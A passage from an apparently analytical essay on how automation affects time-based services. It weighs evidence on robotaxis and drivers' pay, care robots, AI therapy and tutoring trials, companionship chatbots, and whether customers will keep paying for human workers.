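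A company with more customers than cars can charge extra, so a high fare does not prove that its costs are high. Kaplan and co-authors' model estimated lower operating costs for driverless taxis than for traditional ones. But according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2026), Tunca and Xu conclude that the operators do not yet have the very large cost advantage they would need to beat platforms such as Uber. The driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi, but a driverless one needs expensive hardware, more maintenance and a control centre.

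When cars travel empty, these costs are spread over fewer paid miles. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. If every mile costs the same to drive, that raises the cost of each passenger mile by about 13%. In a conventional taxi, empty miles lower the driver's contact share because the driver spends time on them, paid or unpaid. In a driverless car, they use the car and the remote team's time instead. Hubbard found that remote help stayed at about 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the amount of help rises with total miles, including empty ones.

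### What has happened to drivers

The best evidence on drivers comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks their trips and earnings. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3% in cities with driverless taxis and by 2.6% nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. In Los Angeles, they fell by almost 10%. Over the year, hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix but rose by 1% elsewhere, according to another edition of The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

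Quarterly earnings per driver in San Francisco rose 16% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, according to Gridwise. The median fare stayed at $16.95, but the platform's typical fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Uber and Lyft may have accepted a smaller cut to keep their drivers. If some drivers had already quit, those who stayed would also have had more passengers each, so average earnings could rise even as the total amount of driving work fell. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

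Gridwise cautions that its comparison cannot separate the effect of driverless taxis from other influences on these markets. Pay was also falling in many places without them. According to figures from the Solo app, also in the *Weekly Roundup*, average hourly earnings for ride-hailing and delivery workers fell by 2% nationwide in 2025. They fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas and rose in the other three, including Atlanta, where Waymo operates. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the city's drivers' union says incomes are lower, but the union has only members' anecdotes and screenshots as evidence and concedes that fuel and insurance costs could play a part.

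Driverless cars have probably affected drivers less so far than their market share suggests. If they took 15% of a fixed number of trips and drivers worked the same hours, drivers' trips per hour would fall by about 15%. The measured declines are much smaller, so some passengers must be new to ride-hailing or some drivers must be working less, though the measurements cover a single year.

Driverless taxis are still confined to mapped areas, and companies pay high fixed costs to enter each one. For these reasons, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) expects human drivers to work alongside them for some time. Regulation adds to the delay. European trials are starting about seven years behind schedule, according to Business Recorder. The rules for those trials still provide for a safety driver, and a taxi that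 carries one saves no worker-hours.

### Robots that touch people

Robots for bodily care are mostly at the demonstration stage, where the developers choose the person, the room and the task. Deployment is a much harder test, because carers or clients have to rely on the machine every day without its developers.

A machine can take over the lifting in care work without saving the carer time. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN demonstrated Robear, a 140-kilogram robot that could lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, but it remained a prototype. Simpler lifting machines did reach Japanese nursing homes. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at one home try a machine called Hug and give it up within days because wheeling it from room to room took too much time. Hug spared carers the strain of lifting, but they still had to bring it, position it and stay with the resident.

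The tasks that follow lifting are also at an early stage:

- **Turning in bed.** In 2025 Waseda University in Tokyo showed Reuters a 150-kilogram humanoid robot called AIREC rolling a man onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent pressure ulcers. Its lead researcher expected care homes to have such robots from around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000).
- **Dressing.** Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a robot arm pull sleeves onto 17 volunteers in 510 attempts, which they published in 2023. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length. The robot did not attempt trousers, buttons or a person who pulls away.
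- **Feeding.** A University of Washington robot picked up food successfully about 80% of the time when people with motor impairments used it for meals outside the laboratory. One of them also used it at home for five days. They directed the robot themselves, which a person with advanced dementia could not do.
- **Washing.** The Japanese company Science sells a pod that washes and dries a seated person in about 15 minutes, for a reported 60 million yen (about $385,000). The first buyer was a hotel. Someone who cannot climb in unaided would still need a carer at both ends of the wash.

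Household chores are easier for robots to attempt because they don't involve moving a person. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes was for chores of this kind. In October 2025, 1X, another robot maker, began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid and planned to have its own staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Remote operators don't travel to the customer's home, which raises the contact share, but a chore still takes a worker-hour if one operator spends an hour guiding one robot.

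Success rates that sound high can be far too low for care. Suppose a robot helps someone every morning with getting up, using the toilet, washing, dressing and breakfast, and that its failures are independent.

| Success rate for each task | Mornings when all five go right | Failed tasks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 365 |
| 90% | 59% | 183 |
| 99% | 95% | 18 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 2 |

Even if a robot succeeded 99% of the time, someone would have to come and help about every three weeks. Driverless taxis need remote help on about four rides in 100, but they still work as a business because a car that runs into trouble can usually stop and wait for advice. A robot that runs into trouble with a frail person halfway out of bed cannot safely stop, and a remote adviser cannot catch the person.

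The safety record of these machines is also much thinner than that of self-driving cars. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in a single quarter, and regulators could count 201 collisions, most of which gave engineers useful information. If nobody was hurt in 510 attempts at dressing, the injury rate could still be as high as one in 170, which would mean about two injuries a year for someone a robot dresses once a day. The mobility robots deployed in Japanese nursing homes were linked to more falls.

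These limits may not last. Data on human behaviour raised the success rate of Figure's robots about sixfold, so a better source of training data can produce large gains quickly. Laboratory results from 2023 and 2025 are a poor guide to what a robot will do in 2030, but they show that robots must become more reliable when working on an unpredictable human body.

Nothing in that list concerns the length of the task. Films ran just as long after the musicians left, and a twenty-minute taxi ride still takes twenty minutes without a driver. In each case the job lasted until a machine could do the work and owners had paid for enough machines. The length of the task did not protect these workers, and it is not what protects carers now. Hospitals already use cameras for much of the watching that sitters did on ten-hour nights, while a person still does a fifteen-minute wash.

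## AI in therapy, tutoring and companionship

Therapy, tutoring and companionship consist mostly of talk, so software can provide them without a body. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, which removes any practical limit on *n*, and each additional session takes only a little computing time. People can start a session at any hour, without a waiting list.

Human therapists are scarce in the United States. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), university researcher Nicholas Jacobson says there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who gave 25 hour-long sessions a week would need 64 weeks to see each of them once.

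### Therapy chatbots against no treatment

Jacobson's team ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, called Therabot. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes how the team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, all with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). They spent about six hours with it. In The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care*, Jacobson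 equates this to eight therapy sessions.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it get no attention and know it. Some of the 51% improvement would have happened anyway, since depression often eases without treatment.

Pooled results are more modest. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, combined trials in university students and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44, compared with a waiting list or another weak alternative. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a gain of 0.41 takes the average person past about two thirds of the comparison group. Shao and colleagues rate this evidence as low certainty, mainly because there were few trials and many participants dropped out. Another meta-analysis,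 *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found almost the same gain for depression (0.40) but none for anxiety across eight studies and 1,161 people.

A chatbot's therapeutic design may matter less than the conversation it provides. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. Both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms, with no significant difference between them. A small, short trial could easily miss a real difference, but if the result holds, many people already have a usable substitute on their phones.

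More use does not guarantee a better recovery. Limbic, a British company, compared its therapy app with digital workbooks that taught the same techniques. People used the app for 3.8 times as long as the workbooks, but it was no more effective over six weeks (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*).

### Therapy chatbots against human therapists

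*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to compare a chatbot with human-led therapy, which took place in Israel in 2025. The trial randomly assigned 977 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The table gives average scores on two standard questionnaires, one for anxiety (0 to 21) and one for depression (0 to 27). Lower scores are better. Only 629 students answered three months after the treatment ended.

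| | Anxiety: start | Week 12 | Three months later | Depression: start | Week 12 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

The chatbot Kai beat group therapy on anxiety by about two points, but more than half of that gap arose because the students in group therapy got worse. They did no better than students who got no treatment, so the result does not show that Kai matches an effective treatment. One-to-one therapy might have done better than group therapy. On depression, Kai's lead over group therapy was too small to meet the trial's threshold for significance.

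*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that compared a language model with therapists on a narrower task, giving written feedback on homework. The trial enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week online course. Most of them got feedback about once a week, either from a therapist or from a language model whose drafts a psychologist checked. The researchers told some participants the wrong source to test the effect of their beliefs about who wrote the feedback.

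After treatment, people with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety than people with human feedback. The margin of error ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. Under a criterion set beforehand, AI would count as "non-inferior" only if the trial ruled out AI being more than 3.3 points worse, which it didn't. The estimated probability was about 17% that AI feedback was meaningfully worse and 79% that the difference was negligible. The trial stopped early with little more than half of its planned participants, which explains much of the uncertainty. Whether people believed the feedback came from AI or a human made no detectable difference.

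People who took the course without feedback improved about as much, so the trial may have compared two versions of feedback that had little effect. But the comparison with the no-feedback group is weak, because only 20 of its 44 members completed the final questionnaire.

AI could save therapists a lot of time. Guided courses like this one normally take a therapist about 20 minutes per patient per week, so 30 hours of work a week cover 90 patients. The psychologist who checked the AI's drafts never changed one. If checking took two minutes per patient per week, the same 30 hours would cover 900 patients.

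In Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 people each had one live session with either an AI system or a licensed therapist, and 22 clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic reports that its system reached and exceeded the highest levels of performance. The ratings measure technique in a single session, so they don't show whether patients get better.

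### Who uses them, and for how long

In these trials, AI mostly reached people who had no therapist. The Israeli and Swedish trials both excluded anyone already in treatment, so we can't tell from them whether patients who now pay for a therapist would leave, which is the most important question for forecasting therapists' jobs.

Not everyone waiting for therapy wants to talk to a chatbot. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa for patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service (NHS) in London. The researchers invited 625 patients, and 99 agreed to take part. They randomised 76 and lost touch with 30 of those. Depression scores fell by about 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it.

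AI can also make human-led sessions more productive. In five NHS services, 150 patients in group therapy used Limbic's app between sessions, while 94 others had standard exercises. Patients with the app attended 42% more sessions and had a 25% higher recovery rate, according to Silicon Canals' *First Real-World Multisite Study Shows GenAI-Powered Mental Health Treatment Outperforms Standard*. The study, by Habicht and others (2025), was observational, so the app's users may have been more motivated from the start. If the app caused the higher attendance, it raised productivity by increasing *n*, because a therapist who runs a group works the same hour whether six patients come or nine.

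Chatbot conversations are shorter and more frequent than a therapist's weekly hour. Kai's users talked to it on three days a week, for about 27 minutes on each of those days. Their estimated total of 82 minutes a week was, if anything, longer than a weekly hour with a therapist. Over 12 weeks they sent 221 messages, or about six per day of use. The loneliest students spent 124 minutes a week with Kai, and the least lonely spent 61.

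Use of Kai also declined, with 61% of users still active by week 12. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites dropout as high as 96% from older digital treatments without human guidance, which is far worse than Kai's result. Students in group therapy attended 10.3 of their 12 sessions on average, although some complained about the travel and the fixed times. An appointment where other people expect them seems to keep patients engaged better than an app that is always available.

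### Crises

Staff monitoring the Therabot trial stepped in 15 times because of concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times after it gave responses such as medical advice, according to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post by a company that argues for therapist-led care. With 106 users at six hours each, those 28 interventions come to about one for every 23 hours of conversation. "Patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back," Heinz told The Brighter Side of News. The researchers warned, according to Dartmouth, that such systems can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

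Kai's developers designed the service so that software flags messages that suggest acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flags and respond if necessary. Waymo's remote assistants do similar work, but a clinician answering a suicidal user needs more skill than someone helping a stuck car and may need to stay with that user for an hour.

Existing trials are too small to measure rare harms. In the Swedish trial, people with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects of treatment, compared with 3.7 for people with human feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers recorded no serious harm from the treatment, but with only 88 people receiving AI feedback, the true rate could be as high as about one in 30. Eleven participants across the whole trial reported suicidal thoughts at the end, even though the researchers had screened out people at significant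 risk of suicide.

### Tutoring

AI tutoring has better evidence, because researchers can test what a student knows without the AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI. They scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken without it, and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The average gain across 14 other trials was 0.19 SD. Programmes with human tutors average 0.29 SD, so AI seems to deliver a substantial part of the gain from a human tutor, but the comparison is rough because those programmes usually last much longer than a laboratory session.

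Two trials of AI tools in real courses found gains of similar size. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that lecturers built for their own classes and found scores 0.32 SD higher, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a platform called Medly on English pupils revising for GCSE science exams and found a gain of 0.33 SD over ordinary revision. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more were missing from the comparison group than from the Medly group. If the comparison group lost its keenest pupils, the true gain is smaller.

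Some students learn less with AI. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of those who used AI had it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work handed in much better essays than the comparison group, but their advantage had vanished a week later. The groups were small and chose their own approach, so this alone proves little. Other trials that Contractor and Reyes review point the same way:

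- In Turkish high schools, pupils whose chatbot gave hints written by teachers later scored 0.18 SD higher than pupils whose chatbot simply answered.
- Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it.
- Chinese secondary pupils who used AI lost marks in exams mainly if they finished their homework fastest. Those who took as long as pupils without AI scored the same.

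The Chinese result matters for timed services because a human tutor keeps the pupil working until the hour is up, whereas a chatbot lets the pupil finish in ten minutes and stop. Contractor and Reyes held study time almost constant, and they warn that outside the laboratory many students probably use AI to save time. Parents therefore pay a tutor partly to make the child study for the full hour, and with a chatbot someone else has to enforce that.

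Students also overestimate the benefit of studying with AI. Those who had studied without it guessed that using it would have raised their scores a week later by 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was about four. Families who make the same mistake may drop a human tutor sooner than the results justify.

The closest comparison of AI with human tutors is *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi. In the study, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through maths questions online. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a text chat with an AI whose every message a tutor approved or edited first.

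| Help after a mistake | Right on the second attempt | Eventually right on the same topic | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| AI with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The AI's 5.5-point lead in the last column could be chance, since the margin of error runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. But the AI was clearly no worse than the human tutors on their own, and both helped pupils correct a mistake far better than a hint did.

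The tutors sent 76% of the AI's 3,617 messages with no more than two characters changed. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Of their edits, 44% adjusted the pace, usually because the AI kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another 20% adjusted the tone, for example by greeting a pupil they had helped before. So the tutors' remaining work was mostly keeping pupils from giving up.

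When asked which feature was most useful, 82% of the tutors chose being able to help several pupils at once. If approving a message took no time and rewriting one took as long as writing it, a tutor who rewrote a quarter of the messages could handle about four pupils. Reading takes some time, so the real number is lower, but *n* still clearly rises above 1. Tutors who already work by text chat are the most exposed, because the pupil sees the same window whether a person or an AI is typing. Here too, the session breaks into separate chats, each of which begins with a mistake and ends when the pupil has corrected it.

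Most pupils in these trials had no private tutor, because one-to-one tutoring costs too much for most schools and families. For them, AI adds tutoring that nobody would have paid for. Trials in schools cannot show whether parents who now pay for a weekly lesson will cancel it.

### Companionship

The evidence on companionship is the weakest of the three, particularly for older people. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello et al., 2026) found a mild to moderate fall in loneliness (0.35 SD) among older users of talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots. This figure compares the same people before and after, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre et al., 2026) included only randomised trials,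 eight in all, with 611 people over 2 to 12 weeks. It found a small improvement in depression (0.25 SD) and no significant effect on loneliness, which only three trials measured. The margin of error for loneliness was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

Both reviews mostly describe older technology. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues found used a large language model, and many of the rest used devices such as the Amazon Echo. Today's chatbots hold a conversation far better, so these results may underestimate them.

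Studies of people who live alone are somewhat more encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people with a smart speaker, in which frequent users were less lonely after two months. People who are already becoming more sociable might also talk to a speaker more often, so the speaker may not be the cause. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* reports that eight people with early dementia who tried a companion based on GPT-4 for about a month liked its novelty but stressed that it could not replace human contact.

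Among adults in general, talking with an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments lasting up to a week in which it relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking with a stranger. In another experiment, texting daily with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

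Over longer periods, talking to AI may crowd out talking to people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the study attributes to less contact with people. The direction of cause is uncertain, because losing friends might also lead someone to use a chatbot. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

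*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives firmer evidence from a randomised experiment. Researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to stop using AI, some for a day and others for two weeks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with others. Yet participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. One possible explanation is that people now ask software questions they once asked a colleague or neighbour, and so lose the small talk that came with them. The participants could return to human company when they stopped. A housebound widower with few visitors may not be able to, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would leave him worse off.

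Nearly all the contact at stake in these studies is unpaid, so AI can displace much of it without removing a job. Paid companionship usually comes with other work. A home-care worker who chats while making breakfast would still have to come and make it, even if the client talked to a chatbot for the rest of the day.

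## When customers want a person

Some customers might still choose a human teacher or counsellor over a chatbot that did the job equally well. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, bases an optimistic forecast for jobs on this preference. Imas expects people to spend much of what they gain from cheaper goods on relational work such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and live performance. People would still have jobs in these fields even if machines could do everything else that workers do.

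Imas compares this with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As people got richer, they spent a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved into factories and then into services. On this view, workers will move next into relational work.

The forecast assumes that richer people want more relational work, which fits the large income effects that Comin and colleagues found across 39 countries. It also assumes that buyers will turn down a machine that does the job equally well for less money, and there is less evidence for that.

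### Art prints, coffee shops and rich households

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI was involved, and they varied the number of copies. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas attributes this to people seeing anything AI has touched as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. In 2026, Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, which doesn't match the 21%, but on either account rarity adds more value to human-made prints.

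Exclusivity matters less in most timed services than in art. Nobody else can receive the hour a night nurse spends with one patient, but the patient's family wouldn't value it more if the neighbours had failed to get a nurse. The result bears more closely on concerts and sought-after private tutors. Exclusivity can also raise the price people will pay for things that no particular person made. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product once they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it.

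In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) cite another finding by Mandel and Imas, that even slight AI involvement lowered an artwork's value disproportionately, as if it contaminated the whole piece. If clients of timed services reacted the same way, a therapist who let software write the notes could lose much of the advantage of being human. The Swedish trial of feedback on therapy homework gives some reason to doubt this, since people improved equally whether they believed the feedback came from AI or from a therapist. But that trial measured symptoms, and participants didn't have to decide what to pay.

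Imas cites the high spending of rich households on dining out, entertainment and education, as well as work by Joachim Hubmer showing that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Relational categories together employ nearly 50 million Americans. The spending evidence shows that richer people buy more of what workers currently provide, but not that they would refuse an equally good machine, because for most of this work none has been on sale.

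Starbucks comes closest to a test of whether customers want a person. The company had long had the technology to make coffee with fewer staff and spent several years automating, but it is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. Imas gives no figures for staff or sales, and better seats could have had that effect without more baristas. A café does sell time in a sense, since customers pay partly for somewhere to sit. But someone who stays for an hour may deal with a barista for only two minutes, about a thirtieth of a worker-hour.

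### Why a customer might want a person

People who ask for a human may do so because they expect better results. Parents may hire a human tutor because they think their child will learn more, and a hospital may use a sitter because a camera can't catch a falling patient. This reason disappears once a machine does equally well, and becomes a reason to prefer the machine once the machine does better.

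Other customers want company for its own sake. A frightened patient may want somebody in the room even if a camera would prevent just as many falls. Software can already recognise distress and respond sensibly. But if the patient wants to be with somebody who feels something in return, no improvement in the software's replies would be enough unless the patient came to believe that the software had feelings.

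Customers may also want a person for reasons of status or moral principle. A wealthy family may enjoy having a private chef partly because few others can have one, and a defendant may think it wrong for a machine to pass sentence, however fair its sentences are. Company, status and principle can all remain reasons to want a person even when a machine does the job equally well.

Some economists approach the same question by asking what paid work would remain if machines did every task better than people. They identify comparative advantage, preference and morality as limits to automation.

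Comparative advantage depends on how much other work a person or machine could do in the time a task takes. Suppose that in one hour a hospital's machine can write 60 reports or watch 6 patients, while a person can write one report or watch one patient. Each patient the machine watches means ten fewer reports, while each patient a person watches means only one fewer. If machines are scarce, the hospital gets the most done by using them for reports and having people watch the patients, even though the machines are better at both.

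This guarantees people work, but not a living wage. If the hospital could rent unlimited machines at £3 an hour, watching one patient by machine would cost 50p, and the hospital would have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same job.

The preference limit covers work that people value because a human does it. Chess computers have beaten world champions since 1997, yet people still follow human players because they enjoy watching a person do something difficult. Musicians and athletes may keep their work for similar reasons. But tastes can change, and few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses were much better.

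The moral limit covers decisions that people think a human ought to make. Some people think this because they expect a human to do the job better. For example, they may think a human judge can explain a verdict better, and a good enough machine would undermine that reason. Others think only a person can bear responsibility for punishing somebody, which is an objection that no improvement in machines would remove.

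### Work the public would reserve for people

In a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested how much resistance to AI depends on its performance. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, each of whom rated ten occupations from a list of 940. Participants first said whether current AI should take over the core tasks of each job, then answered again while imagining AI that outperformed people at those tasks and cost much less. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reports that a majority in the survey supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations with current AI (margin of error 27.1% to 33.0%) and 58.3% with the better AI (55.1% to 61.5%).

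Participants also completed a seven-item scale measuring whether they thought using AI in the job was wrong in itself. The items included whether the job should stay off-limits however advanced AI became and whether the person would feel betrayed to find AI doing it. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally off-limits if its average score, on a scale from 1 to 7, was clearly above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, qualified.

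*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces a list in which clergy had the highest score, 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86, marriage and family therapists at 5.64, administrative law judges at 5.62 and athletes at 5.52. File clerks had the lowest, 2.17. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the protected jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Only some of these jobs sell time. A judge, for example, produces decisions, and people would presumably object to a machine judge just as strongly if it took a week to reach one.

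The 23,570 ratings cover 940 occupations, so each average is based on about 25 people. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 1.7 points, the margin of error is about 0.7 either way. Some occupations that the public objects to will therefore have missed the cut-off, so the 12% may be too low.

A bigger uncertainty is whether these answers predict behaviour. Citizens in the survey said what AI should do, which may predict the laws they would support better than what they would buy. For example, a ban on unattended machines in nurseries would keep childcare workers in their jobs even if many parents were happy to use the machines. The protected occupations also tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate share of white workers and women, so laws that followed public opinion would protect some groups of workers better than others.

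Attitudes may also change with the generations. In Boston University's *Survey* (2022), Americans aged 18 to 34 were over 30 percentage points more open than those aged 55 or older to AI replacing people in several jobs, including trial judges and spiritual advisers. Opposition will fall as older generations die if people keep these views as they age, but it may not if they grow more cautious. The survey predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had not yet talked to a capable chatbot.

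### Stated preferences and actual choices

In experiments, people consistently rate the same artwork lower when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which an AI label lowered ratings of a painting's beauty, depth and worth, even among people who said they couldn't tell AI work from human work. Similar effects appear for music and news headlines. Researchers' explanations include the value people place on the effort behind a work and on a connection to its maker. Most of these results are ratings, which people gave without having to spend any money.

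Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared readers' ratings of a story with what they would give up to finish it. Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the others learned that it came from ChatGPT. The story stopped at a crucial moment, and readers said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending. The researchers then drew a price at random and held readers to their answers, so nobody could gain by misstating what the ending was worth to them.

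Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the biggest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But both groups offered about 18 cents, differing by only 0.2 cents, and were willing to work for almost the same time.

About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. But within that group, readers who saw the AI label offered the same amount to finish the story as those who saw the human label, even though they rated it half a standard deviation lower.

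The stakes were tiny, and readers chose after getting interested in the story, when curiosity may have outweighed any objection to its author. They also chose in private, where paying extra for human work couldn't impress anyone. Mandel and Imas's bidders also spent real money, but they did value AI work less. One explanation is that people read a story once but keep a print, and may hang it where guests will ask about it. Customers use up timed services as they do a story, but some of these services, such as a concert with friends, are also social occasions.

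*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed AI in child-rearing and interpersonal care. Many Japanese nursing homes already had robots by then, but mostly used them to monitor residents while staff continued to provide care. The homes' managers, not the members of the public surveyed, chose the robots.

Taxi passengers have more clearly chosen a machine. Many in San Francisco take a Waymo even though it costs more than an Uber and takes longer to arrive, so some of them may be willing to pay more to ride without a driver. Possible reasons include privacy, novelty and the quality of the driving, but we can't tell from fares which of these matter. Privacy could matter even more in bodily care, where some people might rather wash in a machine than in front of a stranger, though there is little evidence on how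 many would.

Customers can also turn down an automated service. Only about one in six of the London patients invited to try the chatbot Wysa agreed, though some of the others may have declined because they didn't want to join a study.

Customers can act on a preference for a person only if they know when they are dealing with one. A parent can see who is minding their child, but a pupil in a text chat can't see whether a person is typing. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that workers will need a trustworthy way to prove they were involved, one that doesn't require employers to watch everything they do. In remote services, a preference for people will protect few jobs unless such proof exists.

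### Whether enough buyers can pay

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, accepts that some products will always need people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls these "human-intrinsic" goods and says that, because of them, it is hasty to conclude that the owners of machines will receive nearly all income. But Trammell doubts that spending on them will grow as Imas expects. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past, who might have predicted that once machines supplied plenty of yoghurt, yurts and transport, people would spend all their money on singers. In fact, richer societies invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

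Trammell makes the same point in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers. Comparing rich and poor households in one year therefore can't show how people will spend once everyone is richer, because there will be new products by then.

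Imas agrees that a fast enough stream of new machine-made products could push labour's share of income towards zero. In the essay, Imas claims only that relational work will gain spending and jobs relative to sectors that machines have taken over. Imas also thinks performers are the wrong comparison, because education and care are much larger. But care grew while no machine could do most of it, so its size is little evidence of how many clients would insist on a person if capable machines were available. The history of singers doesn't answer that question either.

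Imas told Patel that the missing evidence is data on what people would pay for the same service with and without a human in each task. Patel replied that nobody can collect such data for products that don't exist yet.

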